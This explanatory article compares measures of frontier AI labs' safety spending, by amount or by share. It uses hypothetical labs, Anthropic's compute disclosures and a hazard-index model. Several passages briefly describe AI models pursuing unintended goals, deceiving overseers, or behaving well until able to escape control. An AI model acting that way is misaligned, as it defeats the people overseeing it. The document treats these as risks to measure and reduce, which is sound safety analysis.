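# Amount or Share: How to Judge an AI Lab's Safety Spending When Its Capabilities Spending Drives Risk

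## What is the difference between how much a lab spends on safety and what share it spends?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop AI models at or near the most capable in existence. They fund research that makes their models more capable, as well as safety work meant to keep those models from causing harm. People often judge how seriously a lab takes the danger by what it spends on safety work. The safety amount is the quantity of money, compute or staff that a lab puts into this work. The safety share is that amount divided by a stated total, such as everything the lab spends in a year. A big lab can spend more on safety than its rivals while devoting a smaller share of its spending to it, so the choice of measure can decide which lab looks safer.

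### What a frontier lab spends its money on

Most of a lab's money goes to compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity that runs them. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Epoch AI based these figures on press reports of the company's own projections and calls them somewhat speculative. Spending has grown since then. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026,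 three times its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's compute into three uses. The first is inference, which means running models for customers to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. The second is capability research, which builds the next, stronger model. The third is safety research, which looks for ways to keep models from doing damage. All three run on the same chips, so an hour of chip time used for safety neither earns revenue nor improves the next model. Anthropic describes its compute in a company filing as "a single, fungible pool", a phrase that Gan (2026) quotes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

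*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a reporting format with a hypothetical breakdown of one lab's compute. In it, 64% goes to capability research and development, 19% to serving customers, and another 2% to serving customers whose conversations the lab then trains on. Monitors that check for misuse use 4%, research with minimal effect on capabilities uses 4%, and 7% sits idle.

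Safety work includes research, testing and routine operation. As an example of research, in April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine parallel agents running on its Claude model worked on an open-ended safety problem. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that the agents recovered 97% of a performance gap for about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. Testing includes checking whether a model could hack infrastructure. Routine operation includes the misuse monitors in Dean and Larsen's example, which have to run for as long as the product does and presumably cost more as the number of customers grows. The boundary between safety and capabilities work is blurry, because work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities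 activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to track what really improves capabilities, and they would rather count doubtful work as capabilities work.

### Large and Small

Two hypothetical labs, Large and Small, illustrate the difference between amount and share. Large spends $10 billion a year, 3% of it on safety, while Small spends $500 million a year, 30% of it on safety.

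| | Large | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Safety share | 3% | 30% |
| Safety amount | $300 million | $150 million |
| Everything else | $9.7 billion | $350 million |

The amount a lab spends on safety is its safety share multiplied by its total budget. Large's budget is twenty times Small's and its share is a tenth of Small's, so its safety amount is double Small's. Large therefore ranks first by amount and Small ranks first by share. Their budgets differ so much that neither lab could easily catch up on the measure where it trails. Small would have to put 60% of its budget into safety to match Large's $300 million. Large would have to spend $3 billion on safety, six times Small's entire budget, to match Small's 30%.

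Both labs are realistic in size. Large is about as big as Anthropic was in 2025. Small spends a little more in a year than Anthropic spent on compute in 2023, and it is in the same range as two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. By Epoch AI's count, MiniMax had expenses of $314 million in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai had $312 million in the first half of that year. The 3% and 30% shares are invented, and the shares that real labs report depend heavily on which total is used as the denominator.

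A share also doesn't show growth. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a lab that holds its safety share at 5% has twice as much compute for safety after half a year. If the other shares also stay constant, compute for capability research doubles too, and an observer who saw only the 5% would miss both increases.

People use shares for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to judge a lab's priorities. A lab of any size can choose how to divide its resources, so the division is some evidence of what its leaders want. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that part of the reason for tracking this allocation is to see where developers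 focus their efforts. The LessWrong post *How much of AI labs' research is safety* applies the same reasoning to the research that labs publish. The post reports a robust downward trend in the safety share of Anthropic's output, but allows that the capabilities side of the company may have become more vocal.

The other purpose is to judge risk, which is the focus from here on. Small's 30% is decent evidence that the people who run Small care about safety, but their good intentions don't settle whether a catastrophe is less likely at Small than at Large.

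### Hazard, probability and externality

Comparing risks takes some vocabulary. The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Gan has in mind a catastrophic failure or a loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time: a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. To turn a cumulative hazard *H* into a probability *P*, one uses the formula

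*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*H*)

which for *H* = 0.12 gives about 11%. The answer falls slightly short of 12% because each later month's danger counts only if the world has come through the earlier months.

At low risk the correction hardly matters, and halving the hazard in every month of that year would roughly halve the probability, from 11% to 6%. But at high risk, halving the hazard reduces the probability by much less than half. Gan assumes a probability of 75% for labs racing at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Halving that hazard lowers the probability only to 50%. So what it means for a safety budget to "halve the danger" depends on the starting risk and on whether the speaker means the hazard or the probability.

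In Gan's model, the hazard rises with capability because a more capable AI is more likely to pursue goals that its developers did not intend and better able to escape their control. The hazard falls as safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research, grows. Knowledge that a lab gains today continues to reduce the hazard from the stronger AIs it builds later.

An externality is a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Gan applies the idea to AI labs and calls the result the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any one lab would destroy what every lab has at stake, but each lab considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to go. Suppose one of three equal labs could finish a month sooner by adding 0.03 to the cumulative hazard. It would treat the increase as only 0.01, because two thirds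 of the labs' joint loss would fall on its rivals. It would also leave out losses to everyone outside the labs.

### Three claims about what matters

The case for judging labs by amount assumes that a safety problem takes a fixed quantity of work, whichever lab does it, and that the solution keeps working once found. If researchers need a thousand experiments to learn how to catch a model that deceives its overseers, they need a thousand whether they work at Large or Small. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes this as thinking about "finding a solution to the alignment problem", after which a lab can stop investing in safety. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) similarly lists among the company's goals that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved".

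Some safety work seems to cost about the same whatever the size of the lab. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. It allowed $25 million for a big company to do the same job. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 would likely cost $25 to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth. People at AI labs told the author that the burden would mostly be things like complexity and personnel. Testing is one of the cheaper parts of safety work, though, and if a test reveals that a model is dangerous, somebody still has to make it safe. If that work also has a fixed price, Large's $300 million buys twice as much of it as Small's $150 million, even though Large could have afforded far more.

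Those who prefer the share reply that the amount of safety work grows as a lab builds more. In Cotton-Barratt's framing, a technology's danger accrues as it gets more powerful, and keeping it safe takes enough investment to match. Safety then resembles a tax, a fraction of its resources that a developer pays for as long as it keeps building. Large's safety staff have to make safe whatever the rest of the company produces, and they have about 3 cents for every dollar it spends on other things, while Small's have 43 cents. On this view, whether $300 million is a lot depends on how much work it has to cover.

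Cotton-Barratt suggests that the required tax, meaning the ratio of safety to capabilities investment, varies with capability. The one-off solution and the permanent tax are then special cases of a single function. The important features of that function are how high the tax climbs, how suddenly it gets there, how long it stays there, and where it finally settles. Cotton-Barratt thinks the world would have a relatively easy time if the tax never exceeded 0.1%, and would need very serious coordination if safety had to receive a thousand times what capabilities did. For AI, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Under a function like that, 3% could be ample one year and far too little a few years later.

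Economists frame the disagreement between amount and share in terms of returns to scale. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models identical developers who buy both safety and performance with compute. When compute gets cheaper, safety improves if and only if a uniform increase in spending on both raises safety relative to performance. If performance gains more from that increase, cheaper compute leaves everyone less safe. Gan's model assumes that the rate at which a lab gains safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, but nobody has measured this relationship.

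The remaining claim is that neither measure is adequate, because the danger comes from how much a lab spends on making models more capable, and a safety budget offsets only part of that danger. If Large raised its safety share to 30%, it would match Small on share and spend twenty times as much on safety, so it would look excellent on both measures. But it would still have $7 billion for everything else, against Small's $350 million. If both labs split that remainder between customers and research in the same proportions, Large would be putting twenty times as much into stronger models.

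Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, takes a position close to this one. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that he does not believe AI can be safely scaled, and that the top companies should not use their vast computing power to improve models. Larsen and Dean's example of a slowed-down lab follows the same logic. Capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to serving paying customers, with a smaller part going to safety research and misuse monitors. This allocation makes sense if the slowdown itself lowers the risk, but would be strange if only the safety share mattered.

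A lab's capabilities spending also adds to risk by putting pressure on its rivals. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and the labs have to outpace their competitors to profit from that investment. When Large spends another billion dollars on capabilities, Small and every other lab have a reason to hurry. Large is partly responsible for the risk this adds, but that risk would not show up in either the amount or the share Large spends on safety.

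## What is the safety share a share of?

Large's 3% was a share of the lab's total annual spending. People also measure safety work as a share of a lab's research compute, total compute, headcount, or published papers. Changing the denominator can change the share more than tenfold.

Suppose Large spends $240 million of its $300 million on compute and the rest on 150 people who cost $400,000 each. Suppose also that it divides its $10 billion roughly as Anthropic did in 2025, with $4 billion for research compute, $3 billion for compute to serve customers, and $3 billion for staff and everything else. The rest of the table is invented too.

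| Denominator | Large's total | Safety part | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses | $10 billion | $300 million | 3% |
| All compute | $7 billion | $240 million | 3.4% |
| All staff | 3,000 people | 150 people | 5% |
| Research compute | $4 billion | $240 million | 6% |
| Research staff | 1,000 people | 150 people | 15% |
| Published papers | 60 | 24 | 40% |

Safety accounts for 40% of Large's published research but 3% of its spending, so an admirer and a critic could each cite an accurate figure.

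Research compute is probably the most useful of these denominators for judging risk, because the share then compares safety research with the capability research that competes with it for chips. Safety's share of all compute falls whenever a product sells well, even if research doesn't change, but it does account for the chips a lab could take from customers and give to safety. Operating expenses include rent and marketing, which have little to do with either kind of research.

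Headcount captures safety work that needs people more than chips, which compute figures almost entirely miss. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable for their goal of slowing AI progress by limiting the compute that goes into capabilities. But by that measure, a team of ten who decide when a model is too dangerous to release would also count for almost nothing.

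Anthropic prefers compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development, as the company puts it in the passage that Wheatley quotes. An outsider can't easily check how engineers spend their time, but chips leave records of what ran on them.

### Anthropic's 6%

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute during July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That total excludes compute used to serve customers. Large's 6% in the table is a share of the same kind of total and corresponds to 3% of Large's operating expenses.

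The estimate belongs to one of three measurements Anthropic proposed for tracking AI development from outside: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also estimated AI-driven research and development at about 12% of its research and development compute for the same week in July. Adding the 12% to the 6% could count some compute twice, since an AI agent that runs safety experiments could plausibly belong in both.

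Anthropic published the numbers days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. It expects the figures to shift if the labs do so. The 6% is the company's own estimate for now, but Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor these metrics themselves.

The 6% figure for Anthropic covers only one week, July 13–20, so its meaning depends a good deal on whether that week was typical. For example, a lab might put 3% of its research compute into safety for 48 weeks of the year and 15% in the four weeks before a big release, when it tests the new model. Its average over the year would be 3.9%, but a one-week snapshot would show either 3% or 15%.

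The definition of safety work matters even more. The hypothetical lab in Dean and Larsen uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for research with minimal effect on capabilities. If all of that 4% is safety research, the safety share of research compute is 4 ÷ 68, or 5.9%, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. If the lab's misuse monitors, which use another 4% of its compute, are added to both the safety work and the total, the share rises to 8 ÷ 72, or 11%.

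Some research helps both safety and capabilities. Dean and Larsen would class compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities. A lab could instead class all such mixed work as safety. If a tenth of the hypothetical lab's capability research were mixed, that rule would raise its safety share of research compute from 6% to 15% without changing the research itself.

### What the company accounts add

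In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document American companies must submit before they sell shares to the public. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development. Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers. This is consistent with Gan's calculation that at least 73% of one frontier lab's 2026 compute spending goes to things other than serving paying customers.

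A chart in the trade magazine R&D World, beside Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*, puts Anthropic's research and development spending for the same half-year at $9.74 billion. This is more than the entire compute bill, so it must include other expenses, presumably mainly salaries. "Six percent of research and development" would therefore be a much larger sum if measured against this total than against research compute alone. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments for future compute at roughly $800 billion. Any one-year safety budget looks tiny next to that figure, but the commitments stretch years ahead.

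To compare the companies, Epoch AI divided the expenses of Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai into the same categories. Its figures are below, as percentages of each company's total expenses.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
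| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The totals include non-cash expenses, such as shares given to employees, and leave out financing costs. The table has no category for safety, but it shows how different the same commitment would look from company to company. If each of the three had put 6% of its research compute into safety, this would have been 3.6% of all compute at Anthropic, 4.7% at MiniMax and 5.7% at Z.ai. Z.ai would look the most committed because it spent so little of its compute on serving customers. In dollars, Anthropic's 6% would have been $246 million over twelve months, and Z.ai's would have been $11 million over six.

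Other labs disclose less about their spending, and only about its size. OpenAI has published the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates the later figure to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI's total leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for Microsoft's own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including them might add around 25%, and at most 50%. If total compute were 25% larger, a safety share of 4% would fall to 3.2%.

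Google and Meta are harder still, because their AI labs sit inside companies that use AI chips for many other things. Google says that about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's own Gemini models for businesses. The other half supports both the lab, Google DeepMind, and systems that recommend content. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's total, so a safety share measured against Google's compute would be less than half of the share measured against DeepMind's. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 attribute about half of the compute to recommendation systems. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the computing power that each developer uses for AI rather than the amount it owns.

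### Figures that don't fit together

There are several problems with combining the published numbers into a safety budget for Anthropic. The calculation takes 73% of the $8.9 billion compute bill, and then 6% of the result, to get about $390 million for the first half of 2026.

The bill covers January to June, but the 6% covers a week in July. Anthropic was growing quickly, and You's figure for the third quarter alone is larger than the whole first-half bill. If the safety share was changing too, the July figure is the wrong one for the first half.

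The totals also differ, because some of the compute that doesn't serve paying customers sits idle or runs monitors or internal tools rather than research. In Dean and Larsen's example, 79% of compute doesn't serve paying customers, but only 68% goes to research and development.

The units may also differ. A bill is in dollars, while a lab that tracks its allocation might count hours of chip time, and an hour on an old chip costs less than an hour on a new one. Dean and Larsen would have labs convert every chip to a common unit before adding up hours. If safety researchers tended to get the older chips, their share of the hours would exceed their share of the bill. So the $390 million gives an order of magnitude at best. Anthropic was probably spending hundreds of millions of dollars on safety compute in half a year, not tens of millions.

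Comparing two shares causes the same problem when they are shares of different totals. The 5% safety share in Gan's scenario is a share of all compute, including the 45% that serves customers. As a share of research compute, it is 5 ÷ 55, or about 9%, which is one and a half times Anthropic's 6% rather than slightly less.

The date when a lab's total compute is measured can matter as much as what the total includes. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured up to then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of that year. A fifth of those would be 20,000, or 1.2% of the 1.7 million it had two years later. The promised amount may have been larger, because "secured" compute could include chips ordered but not yet received. Still, the pledge was based on a 2023 total, so the pledged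 amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew.

### Counting published research

Labs publish little about their spending, so another approach is to count their research publications. The LessWrong post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. It used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. It then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the safety share changed over time.

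Besides the downward trend at Anthropic, the post found a rising safety share at OpenAI and a slightly rising one at DeepMind. The author had expected Anthropic to be well ahead of OpenAI, but concluded that someone judging only by current output might rank the two equally. However, the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and the method counts a short blog post the same as a year-long project. The author also warned that OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for publishing a post than Anthropic does.

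Readers of the post found more serious problems. One pointed out that the count missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on its alignment team's separate website, so Anthropic's share was too low. Another observed that DeepMind does a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini and can publish it freely, which lowers DeepMind's share. The same commenter thought these sources couldn't answer the question at all, because the share that matters is safety's share of work on frontier language models, and labs publish little of that work.

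The author replied that successful results would surely come out after about six months. The commenter answered that frontier labs rarely share research that improves their best models, but many still publish safety work, even when it is commercially useful.

If that is right, the safety share of a lab's published papers is higher than the safety share of its research. Suppose a lab completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects in a year, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capability projects. Safety is 10% of its research but 40% of its papers. If the lab becomes more secretive the next year and cuts its published capability projects to 6, the published share rises to 57% while the research stays the same. The count of papers is a poor guide to the level of safety work at any lab. Trends in the count are informative only if labs' publishing habits stayed steady,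 which is doubtful in an industry where research results have become so valuable.

### How a share changes when the total changes

Even a lab with one fixed definition and perfect records can report a share that moves in a misleading direction. If safety work grows by a factor *a* and the total by a factor *b*, then

new share = old share × *a* ÷ *b*

If a lab's total spending triples while its safety spending doubles, a 6% safety share becomes 6% × 2 ÷ 3 = 4%. The share falls by a third even though the lab does twice as much safety work. The next table applies this and other changes to Large's research compute.

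| Change | Safety | Capability research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $240 million | $3.76 billion | 6% |
| Total triples, safety doubles | $480 million | $11.52 billion | 4% |
| Both quadruple | $960 million | $15.04 billion | 6% |
| Safety doubles within the same total | $480 million | $3.52 billion | 12% |
| Capability research halves | $240 million | $1.88 billion | 11% |
| Capability research halves, safety falls by a quarter | $180 million | $1.88 billion | 9% |

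The fall to 4% could accompany lower or higher risk. If the lab's most important safety problems have a fixed cost, doubling the safety budget may be enough to solve them. But capability research has also tripled, and if the danger grows with it, the extra $240 million of safety work has to offset an extra $7.8 billion of capability research. The lab spent 3% of its additional $8 billion on safety, half its previous share. That 3% is better evidence of the leaders' current priorities than the 4% average.

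The row in which both kinds of research quadruple and the share stays at 6% is plausible, since Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold (You).

Doubling safety research within a fixed total produces a safety share of 12%, and halving capability research produces almost the same share, 11%. But a lab that halves its capability research runs no new safety experiments. If that cut lowers risk, it does so because stronger models arrive later and the existing safety researchers have longer to prepare for them. Gan notes the drawback that the world also spends longer exposed to the models of each level. The cut's effect on the share depends on the denominator. If Large gives the freed chips to its customers, its safety share of research compute nearly doubles, while its safety share of all compute stays at 3.4%.

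In the last row, Large does less safety work than before, but its safety share rises by almost half. This might be a good trade if capability research is the main source of danger. It would be a bad one if the lost $60 million would have paid for tests that caught a dangerous model, since slowing down doesn't make the models Large has already built safer.

Large could also raise its share without changing its research. Suppose it relabels $160 million of work on making models more reliable from capability research to safety research. Its safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, but the risk stays the same.

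## Is a large lab with a small safety share safer than a small lab with a large one?

Small is safer than Large unless capabilities spending adds very little danger. Large spends twice as much as Small on safety but about 28 times as much on everything else, so its extra safety work has to offset the danger from a far bigger effort to build stronger models. A simple formula gives the level of added danger below which Large would be safer.

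### A danger index

Define a lab's danger index as

*h* = *C*^*α* / *A*^*β*

Here *C* is capabilities spending and *A* is the safety amount, both in billions of dollars a year. The exponents *α* and *β* are elasticities, which give the percentage change in the index when *C* or *A* rises by 1%. If *α* is 0.5, raising capabilities spending by 1% raises the index by about 0.5%. If *β* is 1, doubling the safety amount halves the index.

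The index is an illustration, not an estimate of a real lab's risk. It is proportional to the hazard, but the constant is unknown, so a score of 32 means nothing on its own. Only the ratio between two scores is meaningful, so a lab that scores twice as high as another has twice the hazard.

The calculations below set *C* to everything a lab spends outside safety, which is $9.7 billion for Large and $350 million for Small. This is too broad because it includes the cost of serving customers, but the comparison isn't affected if both labs put the same fraction of that money into capability research, since the ratio between them stays the same.

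The form comes from the economics of existential risk, the study of threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft that became a 2020 working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, wrote the world's hazard as

*δ* = *δ̄* × *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*)

In this function, *C* is the total output of consumption goods, *δ̄* is a constant, and *H* is the total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls and laboratory protection, rather than the cumulative hazard. In Aschenbrenner's model, if a fixed fraction of workers and scientists always works on safety, both kinds of output eventually grow at the same rate, and the hazard grows at (*ε* − *β*) times that rate. The hazard falls towards zero if *ε* < *β*, stays constant if *ε* = *β*, and rises without limit if *ε* > *β*. A society can avoid the last outcome by moving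 more and more of its people into safety work, but only if (*ε* − *β*)/*β* is below a number that measures how strongly research raises output as the population grows. Aschenbrenner cites a range of 1/2 to 2 for that number.

The danger index applies the same function to a single lab and renames *ε* as *α*. But it replaces safety goods, an output that rises as a society accumulates safety technology, with *A*, a single year's spending, and so leaves out the effect of that accumulation.

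### Large and Small on the index

With *α* = *β* = 1, Large scores 9.7 / 0.3 = 32.3 and Small scores 0.35 / 0.15 = 2.3, so Large has about 14 times Small's hazard. If Small had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, Large would have a 13% chance.

With *α* = 0 and *β* = 1, capabilities spending has no effect on the hazard, because any number raised to the power of zero is 1. Large's hazard is 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 and Small's is 1 / 0.15 = 6.7. Large now has half Small's hazard because it spends twice as much on safety.

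The break-even lies between these cases. Large is safer when its higher capabilities spending multiplies the hazard by less than its higher safety amount divides it:

(9.7 / 0.35)^*α* < (0.3 / 0.15)^*β*

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

*α*/*β* < ln(*A* ratio) / ln(*C* ratio) = ln 2 / ln 27.7 ≈ 0.21

When doubling the safety amount halves the hazard, Large is safer only if each doubling of capabilities spending raises the hazard by less than 16%. The table keeps *β* at 1 and varies *α*. The last column gives the safety share Large would need to match Small's score.

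| *α* | Large's index | Small's index | Large's hazard ÷ Small's | Share Large would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 0.21 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 32.3 | 2.3 | 13.9 | 30% |

In the top row Large needs only Small's amount, $150 million, and in the bottom row it needs Small's share. The same pattern holds for any pair of labs. When *α* = 0, the index depends only on the safety amount, so the amount alone ranks labs correctly. When *α* = *β*, the index depends only on *C*/*A*, which equals (1 − *s*)/*s* for a lab with a safety share of *s*. This ratio falls as the share rises, regardless of the lab's size, so the share alone ranks labs correctly.

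If *α* is greater than *β*, even judging by share makes a big lab look safer than it is. With *α* = 1.5 and *β* = 1, Large would have 4.5 times Small's hazard after raising its safety share to 30%.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses nearly the same function for AI developers. In its model, more compute raises performance, and higher performance makes safety harder to achieve. *α* is therefore the product of two elasticities: how much performance rises with compute, and how much the odds of a disaster rise with performance. In one of the paper's examples, safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute. Large's spending, 27.7 times Small's, would then buy 5.3 times the performance, and Large would be safer than Small only if doubling a model's performance raised the odds of disaster by less than 16%.

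Jensen and colleagues also allow that performance may make safety easier. Few people would buy a capable self-driving car that crashed, so its maker has to improve capability and safety together. If frontier AI worked like that, *α* could be zero or negative and Large would be the safer lab. This is plausible for everyday reliability, which customers notice. It is much less plausible for a model that behaves well in ordinary use and would cause harm only once it could escape control, because that danger would not affect sales.

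### Safety work with a fixed price

The index assumes that every dollar of safety spending counts. But some tasks cost about the same at Large and at Small. One is testing for dangerous abilities. Another is protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because the cost depends on how capable the thieves are. If a lab has to spend a fixed sum on such tasks before its other safety work is worth anything, only the rest of its safety spending counts as *A*.

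| Fixed cost | Left at Large | Left at Small | Break-even *α*/*β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300 million | $150 million | 0.21 |
| $25 million | $275 million | $125 million | 0.24 |
| $100 million | $200 million | $50 million | 0.42 |
| $140 million | $160 million | $10 million | 0.83 |

Fixed costs favour Large, but modest ones don't change much. The Astral Codex Ten essay allowed $25 million for a big company's tests of dangerous abilities. A fixed cost of that size moves the break-even from 0.21 to 0.24. Security against a determined government could cost far more, but if *α* = *β*, fixed costs would have to exceed $144 million, or 96% of Small's safety budget, before Large became the safer lab.

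If the minimum cost more than $150 million, Small couldn't afford it. Its 30% share would then offer little reassurance, because a thief could steal its model and remove the safeguards. Small can get around this by paying outside testers instead of building its own team, and its models are less worth stealing if they are well behind the frontier. The minimum may also rise with capability rather than stay fixed, in which case Large would have to pay more.

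### Followers and fragments

The index assigns some danger to every lab that spends on capabilities, however little it spends. But a model may need to reach a certain level of capability before it can cause a catastrophe. If reaching that level took $1 billion a year, Small couldn't get there on its own. It would be safer than Large even if it spent nothing on safety and Large spent 30%.

Jensen and colleagues model a less absolute version of this idea. In one variant of their model, only the winning lab can cause a disaster, and a lab's chance of winning equals its fraction of all the labs' performance. If performance grows with the square root of spending, Small would win a race against Large about 16% of the time. Even if Small's models were five times as likely as Large's to cause a disaster after a win, Small would still contribute less to the overall risk.

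That protection disappears if Small can reach the frontier cheaply, for example by adopting others' published methods or training on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose Small fully catches up with Large while still spending only $350 million on capabilities. Its *C* should then be $9.7 billion, the amount Large spent to reach the same capability. With *α* = *β* = 1, Small's score rises from 2.3 to 64.7, twice Large's 32.3, although Small's safety share is ten times Large's.

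When two labs have equally capable models, *C* cancels out of the comparison and the safety amount ranks them, whatever *α* is. With both exponents at 1, Small becomes the more dangerous lab before its models match Large's, once it has the capability that $4.85 billion would have bought, half of what Large spent. The exception is a follower that can copy Large's safety work as cheaply as its capabilities. Otherwise, a high safety share at a lab that follows cheaply is probably the most misleading figure in the comparison.

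Comparing one lab with one lab also ignores how much AI development each represents. Twenty Smalls would together spend as much as one Large and put $3 billion into safety, ten times Large's amount. But any one of them could cause a catastrophe, so their hazards add up. With both exponents at 1 and no sharing of results, twenty Smalls have a combined hazard score of 47, against Large's 32. So even if one Small is safer than Large, breaking up Large wouldn't necessarily make the world safer.

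Competition can make it riskier to divide resources among many small labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split their resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do more or less any intellectual work. In this model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed and raises the risk. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on the size of the market.

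### Equal shares, unequal competence

Two labs that each spend $50 million out of $1 billion on safety score the same on both amount and share, even if one has a team that finds serious flaws before release and the other runs tests that nobody acts on. Spending figures don't capture this difference. The function in Jensen and colleagues includes a constant for how productively each lab turns compute into safety, and under that function a lab that is three times as productive has a third of the odds of disaster.

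A difference in competence could easily reverse the ranking of two similar labs, but it would have to be larger to reverse the ranking of Large and Small. With both exponents at 1, Large would have to get 14 times as much safety as Small from each dollar.

A lab that is good at everything doesn't gain in the same way, because the model has a second constant for how productively a lab turns compute into performance. Talented staff therefore make a lab safer only to the extent that they apply their talent to safety. If a lab doubles its productivity at both safety and performance, its odds of disaster stay the same when doubling performance alone would double them, and rise when it would more than double them.

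Large might be more productive regardless of its staff, because safety researchers at the frontier can study the strongest models and use them to help with the research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but presents this as an argument that supporters of racing rely on. It notes that results from weaker models often can't be assumed to carry over to stronger ones. If so, Large's $300 million may do far more than Small's $150 million to help control very advanced AI. But that doesn't make Large less likely than Small to cause a catastrophe, because Small's researchers only have to make Small's own weaker models safe, and they can study those models.

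A safety share can also reflect a belief about how hard the problem is. Jensen and colleagues count a developer as more safety-conscious if it thinks safety is more expensive to achieve. Small and Large could care equally about avoiding a catastrophe, yet Small could spend 30% because its leaders think the problem is hard, and Large 3% because its leaders think it is easy. Large's leaders might be wrong about that.

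### What the exponents might be

Nobody has measured *α* or *β* for an AI lab. The broadest evidence comes from Aschenbrenner, who argues that *ε* is probably larger than *β* for the world as a whole. Over the past century, economic output and, arguably, the danger from technology have grown many times over. The fraction of output spent on safety seems to have risen as well, from almost nothing. If safety goods grew at least as fast as consumption and the hazard still went up, consumption must affect the hazard more strongly than safety goods do.

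That would put the ratio above 1, far higher than the 0.21 at which Large and Small have equal hazard. Aschenbrenner's simulation uses *ε* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.3, which give Large about three times Small's hazard. But he chose those values only for illustration and found no good data on safety spending. His evidence that the danger has grown is mostly that nuclear winter, climate change and engineered pandemics are recent threats. One century of world history, with no direct measure of the hazard, is weak evidence about AI companies.

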